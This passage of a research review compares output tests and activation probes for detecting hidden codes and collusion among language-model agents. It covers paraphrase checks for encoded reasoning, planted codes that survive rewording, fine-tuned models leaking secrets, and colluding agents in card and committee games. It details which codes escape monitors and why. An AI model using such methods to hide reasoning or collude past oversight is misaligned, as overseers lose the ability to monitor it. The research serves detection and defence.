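A warden who can replay an agent's prompts can also read them, which would have easily exposed these colluders. The partner's private instructions contained the code, and its own notes mentioned it in all 40 of the sampled cases with the code alone. PoPLi would be more useful against a code that appears in no prompt, such as one that agents learned in training, but Denamganaï has not tested it on one. If the agents were copies of one model and the code was stored in its weights, an outsider made from the same model would know the code too, and the score would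 shrink. He suggests also using an outsider from another provider.

### Codes carried by meaning

Rewording a message cannot remove a code carried by its topic. If a remark about the weather means "hold" and a remark about demand means "lower", every faithful rewording keeps the topic, so the partner acts as before. Denamganaï proves that the score in such cases is zero if the rewording preserves the meaning exactly.

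The test also assumes that the colluders do not expect it. A partner that could recognise a tampered message, for example by checking for a secret mark, could act innocently during a replay. A code spread over several messages might also survive, because the tester rewords only the latest one. PoPLi finds nothing when agents keep prices high because they share a reward, without any signal, as the second row of the table shows.

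### Anthropic's check for encoded reasoning

Anthropic rewords messages for a different purpose: to check whether its models' written reasoning contains a second layer that helps the models but that people cannot read. For example, a model might choose a bulleted list over a numbered one to store a bit that it uses later in its reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers could encourage this habit, much as CycleGAN's training encouraged it to hide photographs in maps.

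Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, introduced the check:

1. Collect about 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers to maths problems, here from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. The base model has not yet learned to reason through trial and reward.
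4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on new maths problems.

The two copies did almost equally well. The second should have done worse if the original reasoning contained a useful code and the rewording removed it. A smaller model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so extra text without real reasoning helped little.

Roger also estimated how much encoded reasoning the check could have missed. He thought it very likely that rewording had broken at least a fifth of any link between the form of the text and the answers. If so, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. He said a difference of 5 points in a later model would worry him a great deal, because encoded reasoning could then account for as much as 25 points.

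The most recent published result appears to be in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks). Claude Sonnet 4 reworded 9,000 pieces of the model's maths reasoning, as in Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The two copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on maths problems. The reasoning came from a version of the model that had not finished training, but Anthropic expects that any code would have developed gradually and would already have been present by then.

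None of the next three major system cards lists the check in its contents, although later models give more reason to run it. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described that model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had no section on the readability of reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranked that model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

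### Why both results can mislead

The check depends on rewording that removes a code and keeps everything else. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to encode each applicant's nationality in a loan summary, using one of six codes, and to read the code when deciding on the loan. The model's decisions were always right when it had the code, compared with a best possible accuracy of about 70% without it.

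They then reworded the summaries with two sets of instructions. The mild set was based on Roger's, and the aggressive set told the model to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure wherever they might carry a code. The table shows how often the trained model was still right.

| Code | Carried by | After mild rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Format | 100% | 61% |
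| Numbered or bulleted list | Format | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risks | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

The mild rewording fully removed only one of the six codes. The code in lists, the example Anthropic uses to explain encoded reasoning, survived almost intact. Anthropic's models reword maths rather than loan summaries and may do it more thoroughly, so these survival rates may not apply to them. But the rates undermine Roger's estimate, which requires rewording to break at least a fifth of the code, because the rewording broke none of the code in the headings.

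If the two copies in Anthropic's check perform equally well, there may have been no code, both copies may have learned one, or the original model may have used a code that the base model could not learn from a few thousand examples.

A difference between the copies would be ambiguous too, because rewording can damage the text. A model compared the originals with aggressively reworded versions and flagged 16% as having lost or changed relevant content. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half". A copy trained on such text might perform worse even if the original had contained no code. The mild rewording preserved the content in 97% of cases but left most of the codes in place.

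Some objections to Roger's original result concern its use of maths. One reader pointed out that the model may have had no reason to hide anything when doing maths, since nobody had shown that training penalised long reasoning. Roger replied that the result still counts against people who expected a lot of hidden reasoning just because English is inefficient. He worried more about codes carried by meaning, which rewording would not remove, but guessed that current models used them as little as codes carried by wording.

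Planted codes may also be tidier and harder to destroy than codes a model develops by itself. Anwar and colleagues cite an example of the latter from an experiment by Skaf and colleagues, in which a small model trained to avoid certain characters began to replace them with lookalikes, such as the wide versions of H and T used in East Asian text. Unicode normalisation would undo these substitutions without changing the meaning.

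### The gap on the same six codes

Anwar and colleagues also measured the steganographic gap for their planted codes. The sentinel, a model they had trained to decide on loans from ordinary summaries, was right 48% to 74% of the time on the marked summaries, while the receiver was always right. Every code therefore produced a gap of at least 27 percentage points, including the two carried by meaning, which rewording had failed to remove.

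The comparison was more likely to show a gap because the researchers knew which decision the hidden information would affect and used that decision as the task. They had also trained the receiver to read the code, so they could be sure it would try to do so.

Part of the gap for the code in the headings came from an unfamiliar style rather than the code itself. The sentinel's accuracy was only 48%, but the summaries were longer and more cautious than the ones it had learned from. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so style accounted for about 17 of the gap's 52 points.

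The researchers trained the sentinel on 1,500 summaries that they knew to be unmarked. These summaries are a small reference collection, which weakens the claim that the method needs no reference distribution. A general-purpose model that reads the messages without special training would avoid this problem, but a tester would be less sure that it could understand an innocent message as well as the receiver does.

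### Rewording every message

A developer who cannot tell whether messages carry a code could reword all of them before delivery. Denamganaï cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewording cut the capacity of the codes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. An efficient method could hide roughly 200 bits per kilobyte if the text were not reworded. But he also cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which models that had adapted to rewording could still send a single bit, enough to tell a partner whether to hold or lower a price, more than 90% of the time.

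Ordinary rewording may destroy a code without revealing what it meant. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reveal the hidden information by rewording the reasoning of the coin-flip model that had four codewords. Training rewarded the small model for reducing the gap between how much the text helped the receiver and how much it helped the sentinel. It also penalised the model whenever the receiver's answer changed, so the model could not succeed by deleting the information. The gap nearly disappeared. The training required a receiver whose answers the researchers could check and a task on which the code made a difference, so a developer would have to suspect a particular use of the code before training such a translator.

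## Output tests compared with inspection of a model's internals

A developer who runs a model can look for hidden information inside the network instead of in its outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to extract one particular piece of information from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes while producing each token. Output tests can catch some things that probes miss, mainly when the tester has no access to the network or when other software adds the information. For information that a model has learned to hide, though, the published evidence mostly favours probes.

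### Where a probe has nothing to read

Only someone who runs a model can record its activations. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, list four groups who can: companies that run their own agents, evaluators who test a model before release, anyone who uses an open-weight model, and the providers of closed models. The providers' customers cannot, and a company whose agent negotiates with another company's agent cannot record the other agent's activations. These customers and companies can only test outputs, and those tests may not work well.

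Even full access to a model's internals doesn't reveal information that never passes through the network. Suppose a model gives "late" and "delayed" a probability of 50% each, and the sampling software uses a secret key to choose between them. The network computes the same activations with or without the key, so a probe can't detect the key's use at this step. Text watermarks added during sampling work this way, as do image watermarks added to the finished picture.

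The chosen word affects later activations, because the model reads it before writing the next one. But those activations depend only on the weights, the prompt and the text so far, so a tester who has all three could in principle work them out. If the software hides the payload perfectly, an output test will fail too, and the tester would do better to inspect the software. An output test has the advantage only if the hiding leaves a statistical trace or the tester has the key.

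### Information spread over outputs and agents

A probe or output test that scores one output at a time can miss information spread over many. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, cite work by Makins and colleagues in which an attack divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately. To catch the attack, a defender had to know which copies were part of it.

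Rose and colleagues set up a blackjack game for language models that shows how records can help. One player tracked the cards and used small talk to signal when the remaining cards were favourable to a partner, who then bet more. Over 20 sessions, the correlation between the partner's bets and the state of the cards averaged 0.42, while for all other players it was close to zero. The partner's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 in single sessions of eight hands, so one session proved little, but the average is about four standard errors above zero.

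A casino could run this test on its records of cards and bets, without access to any model. However, it would first have to suspect card counting. Probes also needed only one session to detect the same scheme.

### Not knowing what to look for

A probe can also miss things its training did not cover. Mohsin and Rahman tried one on conversations released by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which agents had begun to collude without any instruction. The probe was trained on agents instructed to collude, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89. The output test clearly found what the probe missed, but this was an easy case because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

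A tester can instead look for anything unusual in the activations. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that compares an agent's activations with the average for normal messages. It flagged 88% of colluding agents, but also 76% of agents that were coordinating for an honest purpose and 19% of agents with no special instructions. Unusual activations need not mean that an agent is hiding anything, so this approach has the same weakness as a blind output test.

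### The argument from fine-tuning

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* argues that internal inspection is better against one threat. A company installs a model that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak secrets. When a prompt contains a password, the model hides the password in the wording of an ordinary answer, and the attacker later reads it from the company's public text. The company could try to detect this by comparing the model's text with the base model's.

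The researchers argue that this comparison can't separate a malicious model from a harmless one, because all fine-tuning changes a model's statistics. In models that hid one bit per token, the changes in perplexity and relative entropy were within the range they considered typical of heavy fine-tuning. A difference from the base model therefore shows that someone has fine-tuned the model but not why.

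The problem is similar to cover-source mismatch, because the base model is the wrong reference. A model fine-tuned on the same material without the payload would be a better one. A developer might be able to make such a model, but a customer usually couldn't.

The researchers' evidence is weaker than their argument. They took the typical range from earlier work instead of testing an output detector on harmless and malicious models. They also calculated that a model could hide 10 bits in a token with a relative entropy of only 0.026 nats, but their example assumes that the token the payload requires always has a probability of 30%. Hiding 10 bits means choosing among 1,024 groups of tokens, and most of those groups will contain only unlikely tokens.

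If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and the best tokens from the other 1,022 groups share the remaining 20% equally, the same formula gives about 1.2 nats per token. That is nearly 50 times as much and would be far harder to mistake for ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is therefore much more convincing for small payloads than for large ones.

### Reading the secret from late layers

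The researchers proposed looking for the secret in the activations instead. Their measurement has four steps:

1. Put 1,000 different four-letter secrets into prompts, in plain text.
2. Record the activations at four layers of the network while the model writes 32 tokens.
3. Train probes to recover the secret from these records.
4. Do the same with the base model and compare the accuracy.

The researchers used two kinds of probe. One predicts each of the payload's 32 bits, so the tester must know the code. The other predicts a list of numbers that represents the secret itself, so the tester doesn't need the code.

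The base model also receives the secret, so its activations may retain some trace of it. The researchers therefore tested whether the secret was easier to recover from the fine-tuned model while it wrote about something else. In the middle layers, the two models usually gave similar results. At the last layer, probes predicted the bits with 95% to 100% accuracy in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the base models. The researchers reported an improvement of up to 33%. The signal remained when they mixed ordinary tasks into the fine-tuning.

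The last layer is just one step before the model chooses a token, so some of what a probe finds there may also be visible in the text. Classifiers that saw only the text and were trained on examples with known payloads decoded an earlier hiding scheme perfectly, but did worse on the newer schemes. In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the payload so that nobody could decode it from the text. Probes that did not need the code still found a difference in most models, but probes that predicted bits succeeded in only three of eight cases.

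The tester must know the secrets to train a probe. She can plant her own, but she has to guess what kind of information the model leaks. If she plants four-letter codes, a model that leaks only customers' names might pass. The comparison with base models also does not show how often harmless fine-tuning would make a secret easier to recover, so the argument against output tests may also apply to probes.

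A tester who plants secrets could also test outputs by asking the same question many times with different secrets and checking whether the wording of the answers changes with them. All the answers would come from one model, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning would largely cancel out. The base model might also react slightly to the secrets, so she would need to run the same test on it.

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could make such probes miss the payload, but that a more tightly controlled set of test prompts restored detection.

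### Probes for colluding agents

Rose and colleagues also built NARCBench, a set of simulated situations for testing probes on groups of agents. Its main part covers 17 fields with 50 committee decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Four agents discuss each case for three rounds and then vote. Each case has a version in which all four agents are honest and a version in which two have secret instructions to push for the worse option and can plan in private. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both agents coordinated and voted as instructed.

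Researchers trained a probe on activations from the middle of the network to separate colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the probe's scores for the four agents in several ways. The simplest method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 give 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5.

The researchers then applied the probes, without further training, to six new kinds of teamwork, including code review and news reporting, and to the blackjack game. For each model, the table gives the AUC of the best of five methods.

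| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar teamwork | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures are optimistic because the best method varied, and a tester would have to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS's blackjack games, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of the collusion in unfamiliar teamwork. That result is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a false-positive rate of nearly 3%.

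The probes did even worse on unprompted collusion. In one experiment, two agents sometimes approved each other's work although they could not check it properly. The best method had an AUC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had colluded deliberately or shown poor judgement.

### Both approaches on the same conversations

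For the blackjack game, Rose and colleagues also had language models judge the players' conversation. There were 20 sessions with collusion and 20 without.

| Judge | Help given | Collusion flagged | Honest play flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | None | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 32B | Description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
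| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of similar codes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row shows that a capable reader who knew what to expect could detect the collusion from the conversation alone. Claude found only about half of the collusion when its examples came from the committees, the material the probes had trained on. The probes did better in that comparison, but they had an advantage over the judges, who saw only the conversation. The probes used activations from models that had just read their instructions, and the colluding players' instructions said that they belonged to a card-counting team.

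Mohsin and Rahman tested how much this advantage matters. They ran 2,500 committee discussions based on the NARCBench cases and included agents that refused an instruction to collude. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from colluders (its AUC was 0.46). A second probe, trained with refusing agents among its honest examples, reached an AUC of 1.00. Its AUC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the fall, but the probe evidently relied heavily on the instruction.

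They also ran several detectors on the same 1,000 collusion attempts before the agents voted. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | Messages | 20% |
| Better of two language-model judges | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained as in NARCBench | Activations | 6% |
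| Probe trained with refusing agents | Activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | Activations | 19% |

The probe in the last row was trained only on agents that had the same instruction and could choose whether to collude, so it could not succeed by recognising the instruction. When its training data also included honest agents with no instruction to collude, the figure rose to 45%, but the probe could again have relied on recognising the instruction.

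In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The text detectors therefore had little to find, and their low scores do not show that they analyze text poorly. The best probe still caught 77% of these attempts, probably because it could detect the instruction in the agents' private prompts, which anyone able to read those prompts would have seen.

The strongest evidence for probes comes from agents that had no such instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue the collusive goal and others to coordinate honestly. The probe trained with refusing agents separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.995, while two text classifiers reached 0.76 and 0.81. At the threshold set in the earlier experiment, this probe flagged every run with the collusive goal, but also 21% of runs with the agents fine-tuned to coordinate honestly. The probe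 trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered just 10 cases, and the probe may have detected some other trace of the training.

Comparisons on other tasks have also given mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites studies in which probes did at least as well as monitors that read text, for example at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe. It also cites a study in which methods that use a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit other models.

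All these comparisons used language models or text classifiers as the output test. No published study seems to have run probes alongside tests of surprisal, entropy or timing on the same payload-carrying outputs, or to have compared probes with the steganographic gap.

### Access, knowledge, false alarms and cost

| | Output test | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs, and for some tests a copy of the model | Activations of every model involved |
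| Knowledge assumed | What innocent outputs look like, or the secret key | Examples of the information or behaviour to look for |
| Likely false alarms | New models, software or subjects | New tasks, harmless fine-tuning, instructions that an agent refused |
| Cost | Low for simple statistics, higher for a language model that reads everything | Low for the probe itself, higher for recording and storing activations |

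Neither approach has a threshold that stays valid on every task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their best probe between committee discussions and code reviews, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Honest examples from the new task are enough to reset the threshold.

Probes can require little computing power. Rose and colleagues trained and tested theirs on CPUs alone. Recording the activations takes more resources, and the activations from Mohsin and Rahman's experiments fill about 120 gigabytes. Claude Sonnet 5, the only judge that detected all the blackjack collusion without false alarms, cost much more than the smaller judge.

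### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison could start with four versions of one model: the original, one with harmless fine-tuning, one fine-tuned to hide a payload, and the original with sampling software that hides the same payload. All four would answer the same prompts with the same planted secrets. The output test and the probe would be trained on the same labelled examples, and both would use the harmless version as a reference. The fourth version would show directly whether an output test can detect a payload that a probe cannot.

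Experiments with groups of agents should include some that refuse an instruction to collude, and the tests should run before the outcome is known. Otherwise a detector can succeed by reading the instruction or the votes. Experiments also need enough honest examples to estimate the false-positive rate. Claude flagged none of 20 honest blackjack sessions, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 honest discussions, so a 1% rate meant 19 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate.

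The results should also list which cases each test caught, since totals alone don't show how much one test adds to the other. If an output test and a probe each caught 60 of 100 payloads, together they could have caught anywhere from 60 to 100.
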